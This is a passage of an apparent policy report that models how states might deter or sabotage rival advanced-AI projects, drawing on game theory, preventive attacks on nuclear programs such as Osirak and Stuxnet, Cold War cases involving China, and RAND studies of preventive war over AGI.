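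Computing power is the easiest of these to observe from outside, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that large training runs might be relatively easy to sabotage. But it also raises the question of how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need, and that amount keeps changing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better algorithms and hardware also drive progress in AI. If better algorithms halved the necessary computing power every year, a limit set correctly today would be eight times too high after three years. The threatener could lower the limit each year, but the limit would then forbid more and more ordinary commercial work.

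A threshold based on capabilities is closer to what the threatener fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber abilities. But the builder may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, so the builder could cross the threshold by accident. The threatener would have to rely on the builder's own tests or on spies to learn whether the threshold had been crossed.

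The threatener could instead forbid an activity, such as handing AI research over to AI systems. This would target the step most likely to speed up everything that follows. But automation increases by degrees, so the threatener would have to say how much is allowed and would need to know what happens inside the company.

Fast progress leaves the threatener less time to act, whichever threshold it chooses. If the threatener needs six months to respond, the late-stage program with a 25% chance of finishing each year has a 13% chance of finishing first. If AI research ran twelve times as fast, those six months would contain six years of progress at the old rate, and the chance would rise to 82%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time.

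In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, a builder that becomes much faster is usually less likely to finish, because the threatener responds by attacking sooner. But this requires a threatener that can act within a single period. If progress comes in sudden jumps, even a fast response may be too late. With ε and λ both at 0.6, more than a third of early-stage programs would finish in a single period, before the threatener could catch them in the late stage. Coe notes that when such jumps are likely enough, the threatener does best to attack at the start, which is also where a threshold covers the most harmless work.

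An AI project might also finish without anyone outside noticing. In Bas and Coe's model, the threatener at least knows that the builder has not finished yet. Without that knowledge, four silent periods in their example would leave a 41% chance that the program was still in the early stage, a 28% chance that it was in the late stage, and a 31% chance that it had already finished. An attack then would probably come too early or too late, and if it came too late, it would hit a state that already had the technology.

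## Stopping the program or punishing the state behind it

A state whose program crosses a threshold may expect to lose only the program, or to suffer further harm as well. These two threats work differently, and the state making them may be able to carry out one but not the other.

### Denial and punishment

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in the late 1950s, when NATO was working out how to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder defined deterrence by denial as relying on the ability to keep an enemy from taking territory. Deterrence by punishment relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would hurt the enemy whether or not it took the territory. Punishment would do much more damage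 than denial, but an enemy was less likely to believe the threat and would find the damage harder to estimate.

In this report's cases, the threatener wants to deny its rival a finished program rather than territory. A threat of sabotage is mainly a threat of denial because the builder's investment would be wasted. Carrying out the threat also gives the threatener what it wanted. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) cites Snyder's point that the means of denial remain useful for defence if deterrence fails. It adds that they are easier to demonstrate, for instance in military exercises, than a willingness to punish. This ease of demonstration doesn't extend to covert sabotage, because a secret way into a rival's computers may be worthless once the rival has heard of it.

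Snyder conceded that the line between denial and punishment was not absolutely sharp. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi uranium enrichment plant to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann reports that the strike also significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enrichment. An open attack usually both sets back the program and punishes the state, since it kills people and destroys things that have nothing to do with the program.

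### How much each threat has to achieve

A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two kinds of threat combine. If an attack on a detected program works with probability s, the program survives with probability 1 − ps. Suppose that detection also brings a penalty F, whether or not the attack works. The builder stops if

(1 − ps)G − k − pF ≤ 0.

If k is 5% of G and there is no penalty, ps must be at least 0.95. A threatener equally good at detecting and destroying programs would therefore need to succeed more than 97% of the time at each. If attacks work only half the time, denial alone can't deter the builder even when detection is certain, because the builder still expects to gain 0.45G. Adding a penalty as large as G would make a detection probability of about 0.63 enough.

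| Added penalty | p needed if attacks always work | p needed if they work half the time | p needed if they never work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Half of G | 0.63 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| Equal to G | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Three times G | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The sum sG + F deters the builder, regardless of how much of the loss comes from sabotage and how much from the penalty. A threatener with poor means of attack could therefore, in principle, make up for them with a harsher penalty. The difference still matters to the threatener, because destroying the program protects it from the program's effects and imposing a penalty does not.

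False alarms make punishment less effective. If the threatener would punish an innocent builder 10% of the time, stopping no longer guarantees the builder's safety, and the 0.63 in the table rises to 0.70. The inequality also treats p as fixed. In the inspection games, however, the threatener chose how hard to look, and a heavier penalty led it to inspect less while the builder cheated as often as before.

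### When an attack only buys time

In the version of Debs and Monteiro's game with no final period, an attack sets the builder back for only N periods (the attack's durability), after which the builder can try again.

In the base example, a finished program would take 0.36 from the threatener in its first period, 0.324 in the next, and so on, adding up to a G of 3.6. Let the cost of attack, C, be 0.7, and suppose the threatener expects the builder to try again as soon as it can and to succeed. An attack then keeps the builder weak for the N periods when it can't work on the program and for one more while it rebuilds. It postpones the threatener's loss by N + 1 periods, which saves a fraction 1 − δ^(N+1) of G, where δ is the discount factor of 0.9. The attack is worth making if

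(1 − δ^(N+1))G > C.

An attack that delays the program by one period saves 0.36 + 0.324, or 0.684. That is slightly less than 0.7, so the threatener lets the program finish. An attack that delays it by three periods saves 1.24 and is well worth making.

In Debs and Monteiro's per-period version of the condition, the loss in a single period, (1 − δ)G or 0.36, must exceed C(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(N+1)), which is 0.368 when N is 1 and 0.204 when N is 3. The second expression is also the average loss per period from attacking every N + 1 periods forever, so the condition holds exactly when the threatener would do better with those repeated attacks than by living with the finished program.

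Very good detection can make up for low durability. If p is at least 0.97, the builder has so little chance of finishing unseen that one attack may convince it never to try again, and that attack saves the whole 3.6. But this depends on what each side expects. If the threatener expects the builder to try again after every attack, it won't attack even once, and the builder, knowing this, will build. When p is below 0.97 and an attack delays the program by only one period, the builder always builds and the threatener always tolerates it.

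When attacks last longer and detection is poor, both sides become unpredictable, as they did in the two-period game. The table shows the results when p is 0.3, which is too low in this example for any steady payment to buy the builder off.

| Periods an attack buys (N) | Value one attack saves | How often the builder builds when it can | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | Always | No attacks |
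| 2 | 0.98 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.47 | 5% | 95% |

When the effects of an attack last longer, a larger share of attacks are therefore mistaken. The threatener gains more from each attack, so it is willing to act on weaker suspicion. The builder knows this and builds less often, so attacks mostly hit a state that was not building. Longer-lasting effects work much like a lower cost of attack, which also made attacks less accurate.

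In the last three rows, the threatener attacks about 96% of the time when the builder could be building. The program costs 0.1 and is worth 3.6, so only a near-certain attack removes the incentive to build. Debs and Monteiro prove that the chance of an attack falls as N rises, but in these rows it falls by less than half a percentage point. Attacks are still much rarer over time, because after each one the builder has nothing worth attacking for N periods.

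The builder in this game is unchanged when it starts again after an attack. A real government may hide its next program better, spread it over more sites, or want the weapon more than before. Each of these changes would lower the value of a second attack.

### Interference short of war

A threatening state may be able to slow a program without going to war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls this "hassling" and defines it as limited, destructive force meant to reduce a shift in power so that the two states can keep bargaining. His examples include Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor, the four-day American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Such operations can replace a preventive war and do much less damage.

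Having this option can still leave the threatener worse off. In the two-period example with a visible program, where G is 0.36, k is 0.1 and C is 0.2, the threat of war alone kept the builder from starting. Now suppose the threatener can also cut the program's effect in half at a loss to itself of 0.01. If the builder builds, the threatener loses a total of 0.19 by interfering, slightly less than the 0.2 it would lose in a war. The builder therefore expects interference, not war, and it builds because half a program is worth 0.18 to it. The threatener loses 0.19 that it would have avoided if war had been its only option.

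More effective interference would deter the builder again. If it removed three-quarters of the program's effect, the rest would be worth 0.09, less than the program costs. In this example, interference is dangerous when it works well enough to replace war but still leaves the program worth building.

Earlier writers had noticed that limited force can backfire in ways like this. Schram adds uncertainty to the problem. In his model, the builder chooses how large a program to attempt without knowing exactly how good the threatener is at interference, so it doesn't know how much it can build before the threatener goes to war. He finds two ways a publicly known improvement in the threatener's ability to interfere can hurt the threatener, and shows that for a broad class of models there are no others. The improvement may make the threatener more predictable, so that it can no longer bluff about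 going to war, or it may embolden the builder. For example, a builder might refuse to expand its program by 10% if that raised the risk of war by 10%, but accept the same risk for a 90% expansion.

Schram applies this to Iraq before 2003. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it turned inspectors away, and he argues that Saddam Hussein expected similar strikes if he kept obstructing them. Saddam might have feared the United States more if it had been worse at limited strikes. His expectation is a plausible reason for taking the risk, but his fear of Iran and his distrust of the inspectors are competing explanations.

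Repeated interference also tends to become less effective. Schram notes that once a state detects a cyberattack, it can repair the weakness that made it possible, so an attacker may prefer to save its best methods. A threatener that relies on interfering every year needs a supply of new methods, and the builder learns from each one it finds.

Stuxnet shows how sabotage can damage a program without clearly delaying it. Around the start of 2010, Iran took roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz out of service, and most analysts blame the worm. But the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept growing. The operation may have kept output below what Iran had planned, or used up spare parts that Iran needed elsewhere. Estimating N from the lost centrifuges would require knowing how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded, and whether uranium was limiting its program at the time.

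### What the raid on Osirak delayed

Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it did not delay the program substantially, because the reactor was an unlikely source of bombs.

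Reiter's case rests partly on how little plutonium the reactor could have made. The most compact kind of bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between about seven months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody had stopped it. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. French technicians worked at the site every day and international inspectors visited regularly. Reiter thinks they would have noticed any diversion, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Critics at the time pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980. Reiter answers that some of the French technicians stayed, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

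Reiter worked mainly from published accounts, including memoirs by Iraqi scientists. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, gives the raid a little more credit than Reiter does. She concludes that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower, harder technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, that program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

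Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer differ on how far Iraq had committed itself before 1981. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer writes in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor free of inspections. Perhaps Saddam had given the order, but it had not yet produced an organised program. The difference matters for judging the raid, because speeding up an existing program does less harm than creating one.

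Soon after the raid, American officials called the setback temporary and warned that the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in the bomb. Their State Department assessment of 17 August 1981 is quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). The newspaper adds that the raid and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms and drove its program underground. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors were shocked by how far Iraq had got. So the raid probably reduced p, the chance of detecting a program, as well as delaying the work.

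Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff whom Reiter quotes, makes the best case for the raid. He accepts that it only set the program back, but thinks this was enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in 1991, after which the war and the inspections ended his chances for good. Delay is worth more than it is in the repeated game if something else may end the program in the meantime. If there is a 10% chance each year that a war, a revolution or a settlement will end the program for good, there is a 41% chance that this will happen during a five-year delay.

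Pollack's argument holds only if Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 without the raid, and Reiter's evidence makes that doubtful. Even if Pollack is right, Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later and bring about the war that ended its program.

### Other attacks on nuclear programs

*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), is the broadest study of delay and examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They find that peacetime attacks delayed programs, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important targets were. According to Fuhrmann, the American bombing of Iraq in 1991 had both problems.

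Reiter is more pessimistic. In a brief on nuclear, biological and chemical programs, quoted by the Duck of Minerva blog, he concludes that preventive attacks "generally fail". The two studies may disagree partly because they define success differently. Kreps and Fuhrmann count a delay of a few months as an effect, but such a delay does not keep a determined state from getting a weapon. In November 1943, for example, Allied bombing of a plant in occupied Norway set back heavy water production for the German nuclear program by only a few months, and the Allies later sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock.

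The number of cases also depends on the definition. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer writes that arguably only three attacks were aimed specifically at a nuclear program, those on the Norwegian plant, on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor in 2007. Three cases can't support a general estimate of durability, and the 16 in the larger study include repeated raids on the same country. The Syrian case is especially hard to interpret. Syria bulldozed the site after the raid, but civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can tell whether it would have tried again.

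Attackers also don't choose their targets at random. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps assembled a dataset of every nuclear program that another state attacked or seriously considered attacking between 1941 and 2000. They found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The governments that frighten their rivals most may also be the most determined to rebuild, which would make attacks look less effective than they would be against an average program. But attackers also prefer easy targets, which probably makes attacks look more effective. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked them, while Iran had at least half a dozen.

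Kreps and Fuhrmann find that the attacks that delayed a program came long before it was close to a bomb. One reason, according to Braut-Hegghammer, is that a state just starting out may find its losses too expensive to replace and have trouble finding foreign suppliers. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have more to lose if the program ends. She suggests that attacks on beginners may reduce the danger, attacks on states in the middle have mixed results, and attacks on the most advanced states may speed up their programs. Her main case, Iraq, fits this poorly because it was still near the beginning in 1981 and responded to the attack by trying harder.

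If the general pattern holds, choosing a threshold is harder. An early attack delays a program the longest, but it is also the most likely to hit one that would never have produced a weapon. By the time the threatener is sure, the builder may be able to recover within a year or two. Bas and Coe find evidence that governments seriously consider attacking mainly when a program seems close to success, which suggests that they tend to consider it when an attack would cause the least delay. In 2011, before the strikes of 2025 and 2026, Kreps and Fuhrmann thought that many of the conditions behind past successes were missing in Iran.

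### Durability when the program can be copied

A state rebuilding a nuclear program has to replace reactors, centrifuges and material, and keep its experts. Much of what an AI program produces is information. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, can be copied to other sites. If a builder keeps a recent copy elsewhere, destroying a data centre erases only the training done since that copy was made. The attack also doesn't remove new algorithms, because the researchers know them and can use them anywhere.

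How long an attack would set back an AI program would therefore depend mostly on how long the builder takes to replace its chips, buildings and power supply. That could take years if chips are scarce or the threatener's allies control the supply. But progress in algorithms also makes up for lost hardware. If algorithms improve enough each year to halve the computing power a project needs, a builder that loses half its chips can do the same work again after one year without replacing any. It needs two years after losing three-quarters of them and four years after losing fifteen-sixteenths. These times assume that its researchers can keep working.

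An AI program also remains more exposed than a nuclear one after it succeeds. A finished bomb no longer needs the reactor that made its plutonium, but a finished AI system still needs computers to run on, and many of them for large-scale use. An attack on those computers could limit what the builder gains, although it could not take away the weights. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a finished program is safe forever, so the game may exaggerate how much a threatener loses by acting late against AI.

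The value of a short delay depends on whether the threatener has a program of its own and how far behind it is. If the threatener is four months behind, an attack that delays the builder by six months puts the threatener two months ahead. If it is three years behind, or has no program, the same delay may change very little. A state that already has nuclear weapons gains nothing comparable from delaying a rival's nuclear program by six months.

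In the repeated game, an attack that only delays the program by the one period needed to rebuild it saves the threatener 0.36, so attacking is worthwhile only if C is below 0.36. An open strike on a major power would probably harm the threatener far more than such a short delay would benefit it. Covert interference might have a low enough C, but the builder could decide to tolerate it, as in the example where a milder option than war encouraged the builder to go ahead. If neither deters the builder, the threatener would have to threaten harm beyond the loss of the program, but it would gain nothing by inflicting that harm once deterrence had failed.

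## Whether the threat would be carried out

The cost of attack, C, has so far been a single known number. In practice, a government considering an attack has to add up several possible losses, most of which may never happen. The other state may retaliate, and the fighting may spread and end in nuclear war. Trade may stop, and allies may withdraw their support. The attack may hit a state that was not building the technology.

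### A small chance of a very large loss

In the base example, the threatener loses 0.36 if the program is finished and 0.2 if it attacks, so it attacks. Suppose the 0.2 covers only ordinary retaliation, lost trade and offended allies, and an attack also carries a small chance of nuclear war, in which the threatener would lose a further 10. That loss is far larger than the benefit the two states are dividing because a nuclear war would also destroy much that was never in dispute. A 1% chance of nuclear war raises C, the threatener's expected loss from attacking, to 0.3, and the threat is still believable. A 2% chance raises C to 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 it would lose by letting the program finish, so the threat fails.

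| Extra loss from nuclear war | Highest acceptable risk if the program would take 0.36 | Highest acceptable risk if it would take 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0.52% |

The last column is for a threatener that expects to lose its whole second-period share. Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within a percentage point or two, so a government may not know whether its own threat is worth carrying out.

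The calculation changes if the finished program could be as bad for the threatener as a nuclear war. Suppose the threatener thinks the program would ruin it with probability r, and that an attack would prevent this but lead to nuclear war with probability e. If each disaster counts as a loss of 10, attacking is worthwhile when 10r exceeds 0.2 + 10e, so r must exceed e by more than two percentage points. The decision then depends almost entirely on which disaster seems more likely. A government that put the chance of ruin at 15% would accept almost a 13% risk of nuclear war.

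Doubt about whether there is a program makes attacking less attractive. If the threatener is 90% sure the program exists, an attack saves it 0.324 on average, and the highest acceptable risk in the middle row falls from 1.6% to 1.24%. If attacking an innocent state would also mean a loss of 0.3 in allies and reputation, the highest acceptable risk falls further, to 0.94%.

A threat can also fail because the builder doesn't believe it, even when the threatener's cost, C, is low. In the base example, the builder refrains only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is at least 72%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it will build, and a threatener with a C of 0.2 will attack. A threatener with a C of 0.4 may bluff successfully if the builder thinks C is 0.2. Better information about the threatener's costs would prevent the attack in the first case and expose the bluff in the second. If C really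 is too high for the threat to be credible, the threatener has to change the payoffs.

### The United States and China's bomb, 1960–64

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously his administration looked for ways to prevent it. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The Pentagon drew up a plan for a conventional air attack, and the CIA discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government.

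In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study that amounts to an estimate of C. He warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and that Beijing or Moscow might mistake a large bombing raid for the start of a wider war. Critics would accuse the United States of racism or of refusing to accept communist China as a major power. An attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. The United States also might not know where all the targets were.

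Johnson concluded in 1963 that the threatener's loss, L, would be small. The United States could strike China and China could not strike back, so he expected a Chinese bomb to leave the military balance in Asia unchanged. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected after the Chinese test that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation that the United States let China test its bomb rather than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack. Burr and Richelson think his wish to avoid a war with China mattered most, though he was also weeks away from an election. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

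American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, and in August the CIA had predicted no test before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January, although analysts thought the plant was behind schedule. Robert Johnson thought commandos might be able to destroy the suspected plutonium site at Baotou but would find it harder to attack Lanzhou at the same time. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked retaliation and left the Lanzhou plant running.

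The United States had nuclear weapons and still held back from attacking a much weaker state that had none. This is good evidence that C can be too high even in favourable conditions, but weak evidence about whether a threat would have deterred China, because Washington never made a clear one. When a senior official suggested hinting at an attack in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare, frighten other countries and give Beijing a justification for its program.

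### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, Moscow was considering an attack. China now had a small nuclear arsenal, and in March 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how the Soviet Union offered talks while hinting at a nuclear strike, especially on China's nuclear facilities. In August a KGB officer working as a diplomat asked a State Department official how the United States would react to an attack on those facilities.

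*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) collects the American documents on the crisis. The State Department called the Soviets' question a curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet attack below 50%. Its specialists had noted in June that a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese threat. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly."

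The Soviet Union never attacked, and without Soviet records it is hard to tell whether Moscow was bluffing. It had reason to expect a high C. Chinese premier Zhou Enlai reportedly said that China would respond with a war without boundaries. Gerson thinks Beijing relied more on its huge manpower and the prospect of a long conventional war than on its few nuclear weapons.

China had dismissed the Soviet threats in March. On 27 August the CIA's director told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike, and within weeks Beijing agreed to talks. Gerson argues that the Chinese leaders took the threat seriously because a state would hardly raise such a plan with others unless it meant to act. This is plausible, but a bloody border clash on 13 August may also have alarmed them. Besides, Beijing agreed only to border negotiations, which was a much easier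 concession than giving up its nuclear weapons would have been.

China's leaders then became more frightened than Moscow had probably intended. They suspected the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and in mid-October Mao and others left Beijing. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, which Gerson believes greatly increased the danger of accidental escalation. A threat can therefore raise the risk of war because the other side believes it. The crisis also hurt Moscow diplomatically by giving China and the United States a reason to improve relations.

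### Making a threat more believable

A threatener can try to bind itself by making a public commitment. Political scientists call the damage a leader suffers from breaking one an audience cost. If C, the threatener's loss from attacking, is 0.4 and its loss from the finished program is 0.36, the audience cost has to exceed 0.04 before it would rather attack than back down. With a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 10, C is 0.7 and the audience cost has to exceed 0.34. If the audience cost is just above 0.34 and the builder goes ahead anyway, the threatener loses about 0.7 whether it attacks or backs down. Without the commitment, it could have let the program finish and lost only 0.36.

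In discussing audience costs, Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to an adversary if breaking it seemed to help the country. Voters might be just as forgiving of a leader who backed away from a nuclear war. Actions such as mobilising troops may be more convincing than statements. Mobilising is expensive, which suggests that a government is serious, and it improves that government's chances if fighting starts.

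A government could also delegate the decision to attack to commanders, or automate it. If an attack follows automatically, the builder no longer has to wonder whether the government will lose its nerve. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They worry that an AI system making such decisions could miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could manipulate it.

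Automating the response is even riskier when the trigger is progress in a rival's program than when it is a nuclear attack, because the evidence is much less clear. If a system had a 2% chance of a false alarm each year and always acted on it, the chance of a mistaken attack within ten years would be about 18%. The rival also has to know about the system, since a secret one can't deter it.

Graduated steps can make a threat believable without removing the threatener's choice. Suppose that the attack's total cost, C, is 0.4, split equally over four steps, and that only the last step ends the program. Ending the program saves the threatener 0.36, so the whole attack is not worth its cost. After the first step, however, the remaining steps cost only 0.3, so the threatener will carry on. A builder that understands this gives up after the first step to avoid wasting more money, which makes that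 step worth taking. A builder that foresees the first step never starts the program.

Carrying out the sabotage in steps takes longer, so the builder may be able to hide or finish its program between them. The builder can also retaliate after each step. If retaliation raised the threatener's loss from each step to 0.15, then after the first step it would still face a total loss of 0.45 from the remaining ones, so it would stop.

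In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described another approach, the "threat that leaves something to chance." Suppose each side would lose 10 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat to start one deliberately over a loss of 0.36. But the threatener might start a confrontation with a 3% risk of escalating to nuclear war, because its expected loss from war would be 0.3, which is less than 0.36. The builder would face the same expected loss, which is more than the net 0.26 it would gain from the program, so it wouldn't start the program if it expected to face that risk.

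If the builder had already spent its 0.1, it would gain 0.36 by finishing and might accept the 3% risk. The outcome would then depend on which side would accept more risk. The most risk a side would accept is what it has at stake divided by what it would lose in a war, which is 3.6% for both sides here. A threatener with 0.72 at stake would accept up to 7.2% and could hold out longer. But the threat works only if the danger is real, and over ten confrontations with a 3% risk each, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 26%.

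### The trouble with secret sabotage

A threatener can also try to lower C by acting covertly. If the builder can't prove who was responsible, it has less reason to retaliate, and the threatener's allies have less to condemn. Robert Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible option against China, as long as the United States could deny involvement. Kennedy had mused about sending an "anonymous airplane."

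A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a secret method of sabotage may be useless once the rival learns of it. General hints are less likely to expose the method, but they are also less convincing, because a state that lacks the ability can make them too.

The builder also learns little from covert sabotage that looks like an accident, whereas one open attack would remove all doubt. Suppose the builder initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is sabotaging its program, and that serious failures happen in 30% of attempts without sabotage and 80% with it. After one failure, the builder's belief rises to 40%, and after two it rises to 64%. Even if the builder thought a saboteur would always stop it eventually, it would need three failures before its belief passed 72%.

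A builder that blames its own engineers may conclude that the technology is too difficult and give up, but it may instead hire better engineers and try again. It also doesn't learn which activity provoked the sabotage, so it can't tell what it would have to stop doing to prevent more.

A threatener could privately admit responsibility. The builder would then get the message without a public humiliation that might force it to retaliate. But the builder could publish the admission, and the threatener would lose much of what it had gained by acting secretly. Moscow made a similar compromise in 1969, when it privately sounded out other governments and the warning reached Beijing through the American press.

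### Would nuclear powers attack each other's AI projects?

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to preventive war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

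This is a problem for deterring the leading AI project, because the state making the threat would usually be behind. The components of C suggest one possible explanation. A state with AGI may expect to win more easily and knows from experience what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. As quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it finds attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

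RAND exercises offer some support for this worry. Participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because people in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences. But a government that skipped its usual reviews would be more likely to act on a false belief.

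Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would attack. First, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Second, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a program. Third, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. The first reason concerns L, and the third mostly concerns C.

The doubt about L may be the least likely to last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a leader can believe this about economic competition without expecting AI to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving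 themselves at an accelerating rate. But the United States began with a naval blockade of Cuba instead of an air strike, so the crisis is better evidence that a state will risk nuclear war than that it will attack a nuclear power's territory.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want to race to superintelligence. Such people might assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race also increases the risk of a great-power war. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it doesn't show that foreign leaders accept them. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who shared that doubt would have little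 reason to attack, at least until they changed their minds.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and because intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. The objection about targets is strong against a threat to destroy a country's whole AI industry but weaker against a threat to disrupt one project covertly, where C would be much lower.

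The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersing and hardening data centres, which would make an attack more difficult. This could prevent a war, but it would also weaken any threat of sabotage that was deterring a builder.

The optimists and pessimists may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a rival's leaders will become convinced that a project threatens their country's survival, and a 50% chance that they will attack if they are convinced. The overall chance of an attack is then only 5%, which fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. If the leaders do become convinced, it rises to 50%, which is about what the pessimists fear. That is still below the 72% needed to deter the builder in the base example, so the builder would go ahead despite the risk of war.

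## What the builder is promised if it stops

A builder that expects to suffer just as much after stopping can believe a threat completely and still ignore it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes Schelling, who wrote that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only with the implied promise "And if you stop I won't." Assurance is a believable promise that nobody will attack or exploit a state that stops.

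### When stopping is no safer

In the two-period example, where G is 0.36 and k is 0.1, suppose an attack does the builder 0.36 of harm beyond the loss of its program. If the threatener attacks half the time when the builder goes ahead and never when it stops, building is worth −0.1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the builder stops. If the threatener also attacks 30% of the time after the builder has stopped, building is still worth −0.1 but stopping is worth about −0.11, so the builder goes ahead.

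Making the threat stronger may not help. If the threatener masses its forces and stirs up its public, it might attack 60% of the time when the builder goes ahead, but also 50% of the time when it stops. Building is then worth −0.17 and stopping −0.18, so the builder still goes ahead. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. A 2018 survey experiment by Cebul and his co-authors, which gave 1,028 Americans an imaginary dispute with China, found a similar trade-off for power. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. A past record of restraint made the promises more believable. Members of the public may not reason as leaders do, but the result fits the poor record of American threats, which have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time by the counts Pauly cites.

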